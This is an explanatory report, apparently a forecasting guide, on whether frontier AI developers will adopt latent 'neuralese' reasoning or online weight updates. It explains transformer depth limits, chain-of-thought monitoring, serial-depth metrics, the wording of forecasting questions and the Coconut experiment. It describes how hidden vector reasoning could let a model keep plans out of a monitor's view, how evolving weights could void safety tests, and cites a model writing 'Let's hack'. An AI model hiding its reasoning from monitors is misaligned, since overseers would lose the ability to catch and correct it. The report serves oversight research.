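# Forecasting whether frontier AI developers will adopt latent reasoning or online weight updates

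## Latent reasoning and online weight updates explained

A large language model is a program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. The companies that train the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Their current models work through hard problems mostly by writing text, and the numbers that make up a released model stay the same until the next release.

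Researchers know ways to change either property. A model could do long reasoning in internal vectors, which are lists of numbers that people can't read as text. This is latent reasoning, which many people call "neuralese". Or a model could keep adjusting its weights using the data it processes during use, which is called an online weight update. Forecasting whether a frontier developer will adopt either one requires some understanding of how the present design works and what it rules out.

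### From a question to a token

Suppose a depot receives 17 crates of 24 bottles, and 39 of the bottles have broken in transit. Working out how many are intact takes two steps: 17 × 24 = 408, then 408 − 39 = 369.

The model receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, which goes into the bottom of a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the vectors and sends new ones to the layer above. The multipliers in that arithmetic are the model's weights, or parameters. One run from the bottom of the stack to the top is called a forward pass. The vector that comes out at the top gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. A reply of 300 tokens normally takes about 300 passes.

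Nearly all frontier models are transformers, whose layers use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of the text. While the model processes the question mark at the end of the bottle problem, a layer halfway up can use what lower layers computed for "17" and "24" a few tokens earlier. The program stores those earlier results in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every pass. The cache applies only to one stretch of text and doesn't alter the weights.

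Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of human-written text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts many problems, a checker compares each final answer with the right one (369, here), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever produced the correct answers more likely. The text that a model writes for itself on the way to an answer is its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several frontier developers and outside groups, points out that reinforcement learning usually does not grade this text directly, and so shapes it only through the answers that follow.

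### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A current frontier model can probably do a calculation this small without written steps, so this example uses a much shallower model with just enough layers for the multiplication. At the end of the question, its top layer holds a vector that encodes 408, but no layers remain for the subtraction.

The next pass cannot pick the result up from the cache either. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, state the restriction exactly. Number the positions in the text by t and the layers by ℓ. The computation at position t and layer ℓ can then use earlier results only from the set

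{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t, ℓ′ < ℓ}

or, in words, results from earlier positions at lower layers. Half-finished work does survive in the cache, and a later pass can carry it further, but only from the height at which it stopped. Something the model worked out at layer 60 is of use from layer 61 upwards and never at layer 1. The output of the top layer does not enter the cache at all.

Only the chosen token returns to the first layer. If the model writes "408", the next pass starts with 408 at the first layer and can use every layer to subtract 39. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory, and conclude that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps in a transformer must pass through it at some point. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) represents this as a grid in which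 hidden computation can move "up" to the next layer or "right" to a later token, but not "down". A longer prompt gives the model more material to work on at once, but does not allow a longer series of hidden steps. The length of that series is proportional to the number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026).

Text also passes little information back to the model. A token drawn from a vocabulary of size |V| carries at most log₂|V| bits. One transformer that Brown-Cohen and colleagues built as a test case has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and internal vectors of 2,048 numbers. Each token can carry a little over 17 bits, while each vector takes up 32,768 bits at 16 bits per number. Much of the vector may be redundant, so the ratio overstates what the model loses. Still, if the shallow model had also roughly estimated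 that the answer was near 370, writing "408" would not pass on that estimate. The model would have to use more tokens to write the estimate down, or work it out again.

Engineers accepted this limit to make training fast, not for safety. In pre-training the whole text is known in advance, so the hardware can compute layer 1 for every position at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at each position needed the top-layer result from the position before, the hardware would have to process the positions one at a time. Wang and colleagues observe that the limit doesn't speed up text generation, because the model produces tokens one at a time anyway. Similarly, the blog Astral Codex Ten says that developers used the chain of thought because they wanted more capable models, and that its readability was a coincidence.

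The architecture also doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean. A model could in principle write "crate" whenever it needed to store 408. This is unlikely, according to Korbak and colleagues, because pre-training gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. Further reinforcement learning could weaken that tendency. The same paper distinguishes the *necessity* of writing out reasoning from the *propensity* to do so. A strong model may write "17 × 24 = 408" out of habit even if it could multiply the numbers without writing anything, but it has to write out its reasoning to work through a long proof. Only the necessity comes from the architecture, and latent reasoning would remove that necessity.

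### Feeding back a vector instead of a token

Latent reasoning sends a model's internal state from later layers back to earlier ones. In the simplest version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call continuous latent chain of thought, the program takes the vector from the top of the stack and uses it as the input to the bottom of the next pass, without picking a token. The shallow model would then multiply in one pass, subtract in the next and write "369". It would never write "408", so someone checking the work would see only the question and the answer. Feeding an internal state back into layers it has already passed through is called recurrence.

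A model can use the vector along with the token instead of replacing the token. The full-bandwidth transformer still picks a token, and a learned gate combines it with the previous top-layer vector before the next pass. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) extends the idea by also giving shallow layers the separate outputs of the deeper layers at the preceding position. These models still produce ordinary text, so a reader might see a correct step such as "17 × 24 = 408" without seeing what other information was passed along with it. A visible chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks latent reasoning.

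Feedback hardly lengthens the computation a model can do during generation. With T tokens and L layers, the longest chain of computation grows in proportion to T × L with or without feedback, as Wang and colleagues note, because written reasoning already sends each token back through the whole stack of layers. Feedback reduces how much information has to pass through the token each time. This is the effect that matters for oversight, because a long computation with frequent readable steps becomes one with no readable steps, or with steps that show only some of the information passed on.

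Recurrence can also happen inside a single forward pass. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before emitting a token as usual. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which gives eight layers of processing from four layers of weights. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) recounts a press report that attributed looping to OpenAI's Astra model.

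These designs differ greatly in how much hidden processing they allow. In a model with 100 layers, running the whole stack twice per token allows 200 layers of processing before any readable output appears. Feeding the vector back for 500 steps without producing a token allows 50,000. Both designs are recurrent, so a forecast about "recurrent models" that doesn't specify which kind could come true even if most of the reasoning remains in readable text.

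The vectors might be more readable than the word "neuralese" suggests. Interpretability researchers have tools that turn an internal vector into the tokens it most resembles, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such tools might work on latent thoughts too. They assume in their calculations that the thoughts are opaque, which is a reasonable default but not a finding.

### Changing the weights after release

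The other change concerns what happens between conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes present practice as a sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Suppose a worker at the depot tells the model that the firm's crates hold 24 bottles. The model can use this for the rest of the conversation because the sentence is part of its input, but its weights don't change. If someone asks in a new conversation a week later how many bottles are in 17 crates, the model has no way to know.

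Products work around this in several ways without changing the deployed weights. With text memory, the program saves a line such as "crates hold 24 bottles" in a database and adds it to the input of later conversations. The publication Transformer describes Claude's memory this way in *Teaching AI to learn*, and compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to check his notes. Retrieval works similarly, except that the program searches a store of documents or the web and inserts a relevant passage, for example from the depot's packing manual. In both cases the model answers 408 because the figure 24 appears as text in its input, and it loses access to that figure if someone deletes the note or the manual.

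Scheduled retraining also changes weights, but only between versions. The developer collects feedback over some months, trains a new version, tests it and releases it in place of the old one. Each version stays fixed while it is in service, so a developer that released a new version every month would still be following current practice. Outsiders have limited means of checking this, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that developers disclose little about how often they update.

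With an online weight update, the worker's correction becomes training data. An algorithm uses it to change some of the deployed model's weights, so in a later conversation the model answers 408 without a note in its input or a document to consult. The update might change the main weights or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared, frozen model. An adapter that the developer trains once and then ships is an ordinary release on a small scale, but one that keeps changing with each customer's corrections is an online weight update.

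"Continual learning", the most common term in public discussion, is broader than online weight updates. It means acquiring new knowledge or skills over time without losing old ones, by any method. Many writers use it for changes to the weights, but a model that keeps good enough notes might also qualify, so a company that announces continual learning may not be updating any weights.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a kind of memory that fits neither description well, a store that keeps internal vectors instead of text from one session to the next. The weights stay fixed, but nobody can read the contents. If the model can retrieve a vector, modify it and store it again, the hidden computation behind a stored item can grow without limit. Whether such a system counts towards a forecast will depend on how the forecasting question is worded.

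### What oversight stands to lose

Developers already use the chain of thought as a safety check. A monitor, usually another AI system, reads the text and flags anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. Models sometimes state their intentions outright; Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example. Monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect properties of a model's behaviour, a core pillar of the company's safety cases (its structured arguments that a system is safe enough). The check has known limits, since the text is an incomplete record, some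 harmful acts take little reasoning, and a future model might learn to keep its plans out of the text. But as long as difficult plans need written steps, hiding them takes some effort. A model that could do the long part of its planning in vectors would not need that effort, because it would never write those steps down for a monitor to read.

Tests before release assume that the weights being tested are the weights people will use. A government institute or outside auditor receives a model, tries to get dangerous help out of it and reports the results, which apply until the next version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to use inside the company to public release. If the weights keep changing after the last review, the results describe a model that is no longer in use. A model's tendency to refuse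 harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so a series of benign updates could unintentionally weaken it. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, says that machine learning students are taught early on that mixing training with testing is close to a sin, and that a model that learns after release does this, which may invalidate earlier safety tests.

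A developer could make either change without the other. If a model reasons in vectors but its weights are frozen, auditors' test results still apply to it, though they can't follow its reasoning. Daily weight updates would make test results go out of date, but a monitor could still read the model's reasoning if it were written in plain English. Latent reasoning and online weight updates therefore need separate forecasts, each with its own definition and evidence. The two changes may still be correlated, because pressure from a competitor or a general loosening of caution could push one company towards both. Multiplying their separate probabilities may therefore give the wrong probability of seeing them together.

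## Deciding what counts as adoption

Suppose that in 2027 a frontier developer releases a leading model that runs its whole stack of 100 layers twice before emitting each token, and still writes out a readable chain of thought. Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, hosts one question about latent reasoning that would resolve yes on this release and another that would probably resolve no. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance to a model like this, and a further 10 per cent to one that reasons in vectors for hundreds of steps. The forecaster should answer 50 per cent to the first question and 10 per cent to the second, solely because the questions are worded differently.

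### Rules for latent reasoning

One kind of rule limits how much computing a model can do between readable outputs. *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, sets such a limit for the first AI system to speed up AI progress thirtyfold. The system "primarily uses text" if it performs at least 1 million serial operations while generating an answer, and no path of more than 100,000 of them runs without passing through text. That text must be mostly words, or pieces of words, that make sense to at least some readers. Serial operations are those that must wait for one another's results, and Roger counts only heavy ones such as matrix multiplications. A transformer layer has four, so a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400.

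The second condition makes a "no" hard to interpret. A model that answered everything in 500 tokens would use only about 200,000 operations, so it would fail the test even if it used no latent reasoning.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, keeps Roger's definition but lowers the limit from 100,000 heavy operations to 10,000, on the grounds that 100,000 would already be a huge departure from present models. Qwen3-235B, a deep open-weight transformer, has 94 layers. The post counts five heavy operations per layer, one more than Roger does, which makes 470 per pass. At that rate, a chain of latent steps crosses the lower limit on its 22nd pass and the higher one on its 213th. A model that reasoned in vectors for 50 steps between readable words would therefore count as neuralese under Aether's limit but as text-based under Roger's.

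Other rules require only that some recurrence happen. Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?*, by the user CDBiddulph, counts a model that uses its weights to produce a latent vector and then processes that vector with the same weights at least once more, with no natural-language token in between. It excludes work within a single forward pass, because every model does that. This seemed to exclude looped transformers until November 2025, when CDBiddulph looked briefly at one such design and said it would count. The model with two passes per token therefore resolves the question yes if it is the best reasoning model at the time.

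Wuschel Schulz, who wrote Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* ("SOTA" means state-of-the-art), sets a stricter test. Some activation, meaning a vector inside the model, must be able to pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without turning into a discrete state such as a token. A model fixed at two passes would not qualify. A looped model that could make any number of passes probably would, even if it rarely made more than three, because the test depends on what the architecture allows.

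The two rules also differ on the full-bandwidth transformer, which emits an ordinary token at every step and passes a vector along with it. Schulz counts this design as adoption. CDBiddulph accepts a mixture of latents and language but also requires that no language token come between passes. This transformer emits one between every two passes, so the creator would have to decide whether it counts.

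The title of the Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) is even less specific. It refers to release to the public but names no developer or level of capability. Research groups had already published work on small recurrent language models when the question opened in June 2025, so a positive resolution presumably requires more than the title states. A forecaster should find out what else is required before giving a date.

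A third approach is to ignore architecture and judge by whether people can follow the reasoning. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* would probably resolve yes if a chain of thought started out as intelligible language and further training made it unintelligible. Its creator would probably also count reasoning in a mixture of images, video and text. Manifold's *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* counted sequences of nonsense tokens, but only if an open-weight model that relied on them beat every open-weight model with legible reasoning on two standard reasoning benchmarks. Schulz's rule explicitly excludes nonsense text if every recurrent connection passes through tokens.

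Rules about legibility are closer to what overseers care about, but nobody can apply them until the model exists, and people will disagree about how much of a garbled text they can follow. Rules about architecture let people decide from a design document whether a model counts as adoption, but they don't account for what training does to the text.

### Opaque serial depth

People can disagree about what counts as a layer or a heavy operation, as the two counts for Roger's definition show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this disagreement by using a measure from computational complexity theory. They treat a model as a circuit, a network of gates that each do one simple operation on at most two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can happen at once, then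 two, then one. In general, a sum of n numbers has depth ⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Depth therefore counts only the steps that have to happen in order, however much work the model does in parallel.

Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition takes the shallowest. For a network f with S parameters,

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of max over paths P in C of Length(P)

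where C ranges over circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in S. Without the limit on size, an enormous lookup table of questions and answers would make any model look shallow. Nobody can find the true minimum for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound, and published figures are bounds of this kind.

For example, a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2 because it multiplies and then applies a simple function. The second has a depth of 4 because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function. The output layer has a depth of 3 because it multiplies and then adds four numbers in two rounds.

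Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque* serial depth by marking some gates as interpretable and measuring the longest stretch of computation between marked gates. In an ordinary language model the marked gates are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass. The researchers let the user decide which gates to mark and suggest two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what the gate contains, and whether training pushed the gate's output towards imitating human text.

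In September 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made the second test more specific by requiring a readable bottleneck to be "natural-language-rooted". The model must have learned to produce the bottleneck's outputs through pre-training on material that people understand, which can include code and images. A bottleneck doesn't qualify if the model adds outputs that pre-training gave no meaning to, if someone has modified the model so that its tokens stand for some other kind of data, or if training treats the tokens as continuous numbers and tunes them by small adjustments. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the text illegible. Redwood accepted that illegible text could qualify because it wanted a measure that a developer could work out before training a model.

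Redwood also lets each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values. These gates can compute more than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so Redwood's depths are lower. Redwood calculates a depth of at most 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator, which misses some shortcuts. If a forecasting question set a threshold of 3,000 for opaque serial depth, whether this model met it would depend on which calculation was used.

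For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17)

Width is the number of entries in each internal vector and context is the number of tokens. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer, and the 17 covers the smaller operations. Take a model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a context of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷):

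100 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 100 × 86 = 8,600

Doubling the context adds only 100 to the depth, and doubling the width adds 400. Running the whole stack twice per token raises the depth to about 17,200. If the model feeds its final vector back for 1,000 steps without a readable bottleneck, the depth is about 8.6 million.

Redwood found no open-weight model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. It expects the depth of ordinary transformers to grow about 22% a year if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. At that rate, depth would take about nine years to rise from 17,000 to 100,000, whereas twelve passes through the 8,600-deep model would already exceed 100,000. A threshold of 100,000 would therefore separate long latent reasoning from ordinary scaling for most forecasts that run to 2030, but it would not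 count models that loop only two or three times.

Roger's definition also sets a limit of 100,000, but in a different unit, heavy operations. The example model does about 400 of these per pass, so it reaches his limit after 250 passes, at a Redwood depth of about 2.15 million.

### How the rules classify borderline designs

Every row in the table is based on the same 100-layer model, with 1,000 steps for designs that work in steps. Redwood has ruled on these designs in general terms, and CDBiddulph has ruled on recurrent blocks. The remaining entries are based on a literal reading of the published wording, and a question's creator could decide otherwise.

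| Design | More than 100,000 heavy operations hidden? | Same weights process a latent again? | Arbitrary number of passes? | Redwood depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stack runs twice per token | No, about 800 | Yes | Probably not | 17,200 |
| Latent steps with no tokens | Yes, about 400,000 | Yes | Yes | 8.6 million |
| Ordinary tokens plus a vector fed back | Yes | Unclear | Yes | 8.6 million |
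| Abstract tokens outside human language | Yes | Unclear | No | 8.6 million |
| Text diffusion through tokens only | No | No | No | About 8,600 |
| Text diffusion with vectors carried alongside | Yes | Unclear | Probably | 8.6 million |
| Linear attention | Depends on the method of counting | Unclear | Unclear | Moderately above 8,600 |
| Ordinary tokens that training has garbled | Unclear | No | No | 8,600 |

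Rules for what counts as adoption differ on looped transformers because looping doesn't necessarily hide more reasoning. Redwood gives the example of a developer replacing a 120-layer model with one that makes two passes through 60 layers. The depth stays about the same, yet CDBiddulph's question would resolve yes. According to press reports, OpenAI's Astra model uses looping, so this difference may already matter.

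Abstract tokens cause the opposite problem. Some researchers have expanded a model's vocabulary with tokens that have no meaning in any human language and trained the model to reason in them. Schulz's rule excludes these tokens because they are discrete, even though a monitor couldn't understand the recorded reasoning. Redwood counts them as opaque because pre-training never tied them to human meanings.

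Text diffusion models draft a whole passage at once and revise it over many steps. In some, only tokens pass from one step to the next. Brown-Cohen et al. and Redwood both assign such a model the depth of a single step if the tokens count as readable. Redwood suspects that these drafts would be much harder to follow than a chain of thought, and accepts that a reasonable alternative definition would treat them as opaque. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes continuous vectors between steps, so its depth grows with the number of steps. Google DeepMind researchers have argued that they can often tell what those vectors encode. Redwood doubts that interpreting vectors will fully replace reading the chain of thought, and expects it to work less well on larger models. A forecasting question that simply counts diffusion models as adoption would put both designs in the same category.

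Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to classify. Standard attention looks back at stored results for every earlier token. The linear attention in Kimi K3 instead keeps a running summary and updates it at each new token. The summary never turns into text, so a literal reader might say that it passes through part of the network an arbitrary number of times, although the feedback that Schulz describes goes to earlier layers. If the model processes one token at a time, the updates form a chain as long as the text. But an equivalent calculation can do much of the work in parallel, and Redwood's definition allows the model's depth to be measured using this shallower circuit, which gives a moderate increase in depth. Redwood considers the design somewhat concerning, though probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking layers.

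DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, and here Redwood admits to a flaw in its measure. Each of the model's 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers, and each run adds 100 to the depth:

100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200

The procedure takes only 16 numbers as input and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any dangerous reasoning. Redwood suggests that a developer could explain such a case and exclude it from the count. The error from counting it is small compared with a thousandfold increase from latent reasoning, but it could change the answer to a question with a threshold of 15,000.

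If a model stores vectors in one session and reads them in the next, Redwood's definition measures depth along the longest chain of stored memories. Roger's limit applies only "during the generation of an answer", so it might not cover a chain that spans many sessions. Redwood mentions an alternative that would exempt very slow loops, for example one step per day or week, but its main definition includes them.

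A developer could also build a system that encodes its internal vectors as text. Interpretability researchers have trained models to turn an internal vector into a block of text and then reconstruct the vector from the text. If a developer put this converter between each pass and the next, all the recurrent information would go through tokens, so Schulz's rule would exclude the system. Roger's might too, since he requires the text to make sense but not to be faithful. Redwood counts the system as opaque, because the training made the text a code for the vectors. No such product is known to exist, but the example shows that reasoning can be opaque even when everything passes through tokens.

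### Which weight changes count

Whether an existing product uses online weight updates can already depend on the definition. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. It updates Tab several times a day, using data on which suggestions programmers accept. Each version stays fixed for the few hours it is in service, so a strict reader could call this very fast retraining, but most people would call it online learning. A question about whether *any* company updates a deployed model daily from user data would already have resolved yes. However, Tab is a narrow tool, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic will do the same with a leading general-purpose model.

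A developer that retrained its leading model every week on user conversations would fall between Cursor's practice and today's occasional releases. No technical boundary separates retraining from online updating, so the forecasting question needs a numerical cutoff, such as a maximum of 24 hours between a user's input and the changed weights. Weekly retraining would not count under that cutoff but would under a seven-day one. A forecaster who cares mainly about safety might ask instead whether every new version goes through the full set of pre-release tests. If every weekly version did, the developer would still be following the usual order of training, testing and release.

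A forecasting question about online weight updates should specify whether changes to adapters count. Suppose 10,000 firms share one model, and each has its own adapter that the developer updates every night from that firm's corrections. Every firm then uses a model that learns, even though the shared weights never change. A question that refers only to "the model's weights" could resolve either way. If adapters count, the question should still exclude those that a developer trains once for a customer and then freezes.

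Some research models update their weights within a single conversation or task, a technique called test-time training. This meets a bare definition of online updating even if the program discards the changes at the end. If it does, a model that learns from a depot's staff that a crate holds 24 bottles won't retain that fact for the next week's conversations. A forecasting question about lasting learning should require that changes carry over to later conversations.

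Test-time training also partly counts as latent reasoning. Redwood Research counts training during a rollout (one continuous run of the model on a task) as opaque depth, but not training between rollouts. Both normally use backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, which works backwards from the model's output to calculate an adjustment to the weights in every layer. So in both cases, information from the last layers reaches the first in a form that nobody can read.

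If a model's weights change during a rollout, it can use the information stored in them to continue the same line of reasoning. For example, a result from the top layer at step 10 could change a weight in the first layer, and step 11 could build on it, much as if the result had been fed back as a vector. Redwood argues that, with suitable weights, backpropagation could in principle pass on everything the last layer computed. Redwood treats training between rollouts as a separate process because it happens outside the model's work on any one task. If that training counted toward a model's depth, every existing model would be enormously deep, because pre-training consists of backpropagation.

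Redwood sees room for debate about the simplest kind of test-time training, in which the model is trained only to predict the text it is given. It is more worried about TTT-E2E, a design in which an outer round of training adjusts the model so that its updates during use become more helpful. That outer training directly favours weights that store useful results in unreadable form.

The boundary is open to challenge. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* argues that continual learning resembles neuralese because it also carries information forward in a way that text doesn't capture. The author replies that a model too shallow to work out a dangerous plan in one pass would still have to write the plan down, wherever it had learned the relevant facts. This is convincing for updates that add facts, but less so for an agent that works on one project for weeks and updates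 its weights every night, because those updates could also carry over unfinished reasoning. Under Redwood's rule, the classification depends on whether those weeks are one rollout or many, so a question about long-running agents should specify which.

### A checklist for a question that can resolve

- Which model has to change? A requirement that the model be a leading general-purpose one excludes Cursor's Tab, image generators and small research models. "Leading" needs a test of its own. CDBiddulph looks for the single best model on reasoning benchmarks, while Schulz accepts any of the three to five that the AI community widely considers best.

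- Which developers count, and how many of them? The question can name companies or accept any frontier developer. Schulz's companion question, Manifold's *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?*, keeps the definition and changes "at least one" to "all", so a single developer that stays with text can hold it at no.

- Does internal use count? Schulz includes models that a company is known to use internally for real work and excludes those it is only testing. The question based on whether humans can follow the reasoning requires a model with millions of users. A latent-reasoning model that only a company's own researchers used could satisfy the first and never the second.

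- What is the threshold, and in what units? For latent reasoning, the question should name the depth measure and say whether it applies to the most a model does in practice or the most it could do. When an architecture is secret, Redwood recommends giving depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both figures worked out in the same way. For weight updates, the threshold should cover the delay between use and update, the treatment of adapters, and whether changes persist.

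- Who verifies the answer, and what happens if developers disclose nothing? Roger will use speculation about architectures to resolve Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?*, and CDBiddulph relies on personal judgement. A stricter question can require technical documentation or an auditor's statement and resolve no without it. It then partly measures disclosure. A forecaster who gives adoption a 30 per cent chance and thinks half of adopters would disclose it should answer 15 per cent.

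- By what date, and does adoption have to last? CDBiddulph's question resolves yes for every later date once a leading model qualifies. Schulz's asks what is true on each date, so a developer that tried latent reasoning and abandoned it could turn a yes back into a no. Roger's depends on an event, the arrival of an AI system that speeds up progress thirtyfold, and might stay open for decades.

A latent-reasoning question that follows the checklist might read: "By 31 December 2028, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind have publicly released a leading general-purpose model that reaches a depth of at least 100,000 in normal use, by Redwood Research's September 2026 definition?" A weight-update question might read: "By the same date, will one of these companies have offered the public a leading general-purpose model whose weights or adapters change within 24 hours of use, because of that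 use, and keep the changes in later conversations?" Each question would also need a rule for what makes a model "leading", a named source of evidence and a default answer if that source has no relevant information.

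## Estimating what latent reasoning gains over written reasoning

A frontier developer has a commercial reason to adopt latent reasoning if it gives better answers for the same money, or equally good answers for less. Leave aside for now what such a model costs to train and what its overseers can no longer read. The cost of running it then depends on how many steps it takes to reach an answer (T) and how much computation each step needs (c). At equal accuracy, latent reasoning is cheaper if

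c(latent) × T(latent) < c(text) × T(text)

Some methods replace written steps with a smaller number of vectors, which lowers T. Others aim for better answers or shorter text by running the model's layers repeatedly before each word, which raises c.

### How much a word leaves out

People who expect large gains usually start from the fact that a vector can hold far more information than a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and vectors of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers, a token can hold 16.6 bits and a vector 131,072, nearly 7,900 times as many. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes a version of this argument from *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, and adds that the model loses information twice, first when it turns its vector into probabilities for the next token and again when the program picks one token.

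Taken literally, the ratio implies that one latent step could replace thousands of words. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a post about an early experiment with GPT-2, says there are many reasons to expect that the theoretical ratio won't hold in practice. The experiment cut the number of reasoning steps to between a tenth and a third of the original.

One reason for the gap is that the comparison leaves out the key-value cache, which also carries results forward, so the words don't have to carry everything. If a 100-layer model stored 1,024 numbers per layer, its cache would grow by about 1.6 million bits per token, more than twelve times what the 8,192-number vector holds. Later passes can use a cached result only at layers above the one that computed it, so feedback helps mainly with results that need further processing from the bottom of the stack. Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial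 sequences and found that feedback made information from the start of a sequence much easier to recover from the shallow layers.

Picking a token also removes small errors. If the vector for 408 is slightly off, the program will usually still pick "408", and the next pass starts from the same input as it would after a perfect calculation. A vector fed straight back keeps its error, and later steps can enlarge it. However, *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that picking a token commits the model to one path. This allows precise computation but risks an early wrong turn, whereas a vector can keep several options open.

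It isn't clear that present models need more capacity than their text provides. *Use more text than one token to avoid neuralese* argues that a model has fairly easy ways to pack more information into its chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning should be able to find them. Much of the text is filler, and we would expect training to have removed it if capacity were scarce, though models may keep it because they learned to write ordinary sentences in pre-training. The capacity argument shows that written reasoning discards some information, but we need experiments to measure how much that loss matters.

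### Coconut, the 2024 experiment

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The researchers first trained GPT-2, which was already five years old, on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first step of each solution with one or two continuous thoughts. Each thought is the model's top-layer vector, which the program feeds back as the next input. The researchers trained the model to predict the remaining text, then replaced the first two steps, then the first three, until no written steps were left. The vectors only had to help the model predict the text that followed, so they did not have to reproduce the deleted steps.

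They tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented creatures. A typical puzzle lists about twenty facts, such as "every terpus is a brimpus", and the task is to determine whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Training and reasoning method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
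| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| No reasoning steps | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training schedule, with identical "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's training schedule, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

On the harder logic puzzles, ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the model searching several paths at once. In one puzzle, after its first thought, the model gave the highest value, 0.33, to a concept that it then dropped, and after the second it gave 0.87 to one further along a different branch. But models that went through the same schedule and received meaningless pause tokens, or nothing at all, instead of the vectors scored almost as well (bottom two rows). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from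 the schedule of gradually removing written steps.

In mathematics the vectors did matter, since Coconut scored 10 points more than the version with pause tokens, though 8.8 points less than written reasoning. Including the answer, it used 8.2 steps per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning, and took 0.09 seconds instead of 0.26 on one Nvidia A100 chip. A latent step takes about as much compute as a written one, so T fell by a factor of three while c stayed about the same.

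Two further results make it less likely that latent reasoning will quickly replace written reasoning. When the researchers skipped the gradual schedule and trained directly on latent thoughts, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.4%, below the model that didn't reason at all, so the model needed written solutions to learn latent reasoning. The advantage over answering immediately was also smaller in larger models. It was 17.6 points for GPT-2, 5.7 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.4 points for one with 8 billion, but the Llama runs used fewer thoughts and less training, so model size may not explain the whole difference. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models find the switch harder because they have had so much training on language, and that generally beating written reasoning would probably require latent reasoning during pre-training.

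Coconut showed that a small model can calculate in vectors, but it is mainly of historical interest for a forecast made in 2026. Later projects have trained on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, and most of them no longer try to eliminate written reasoning.

### Short codes instead of sentences

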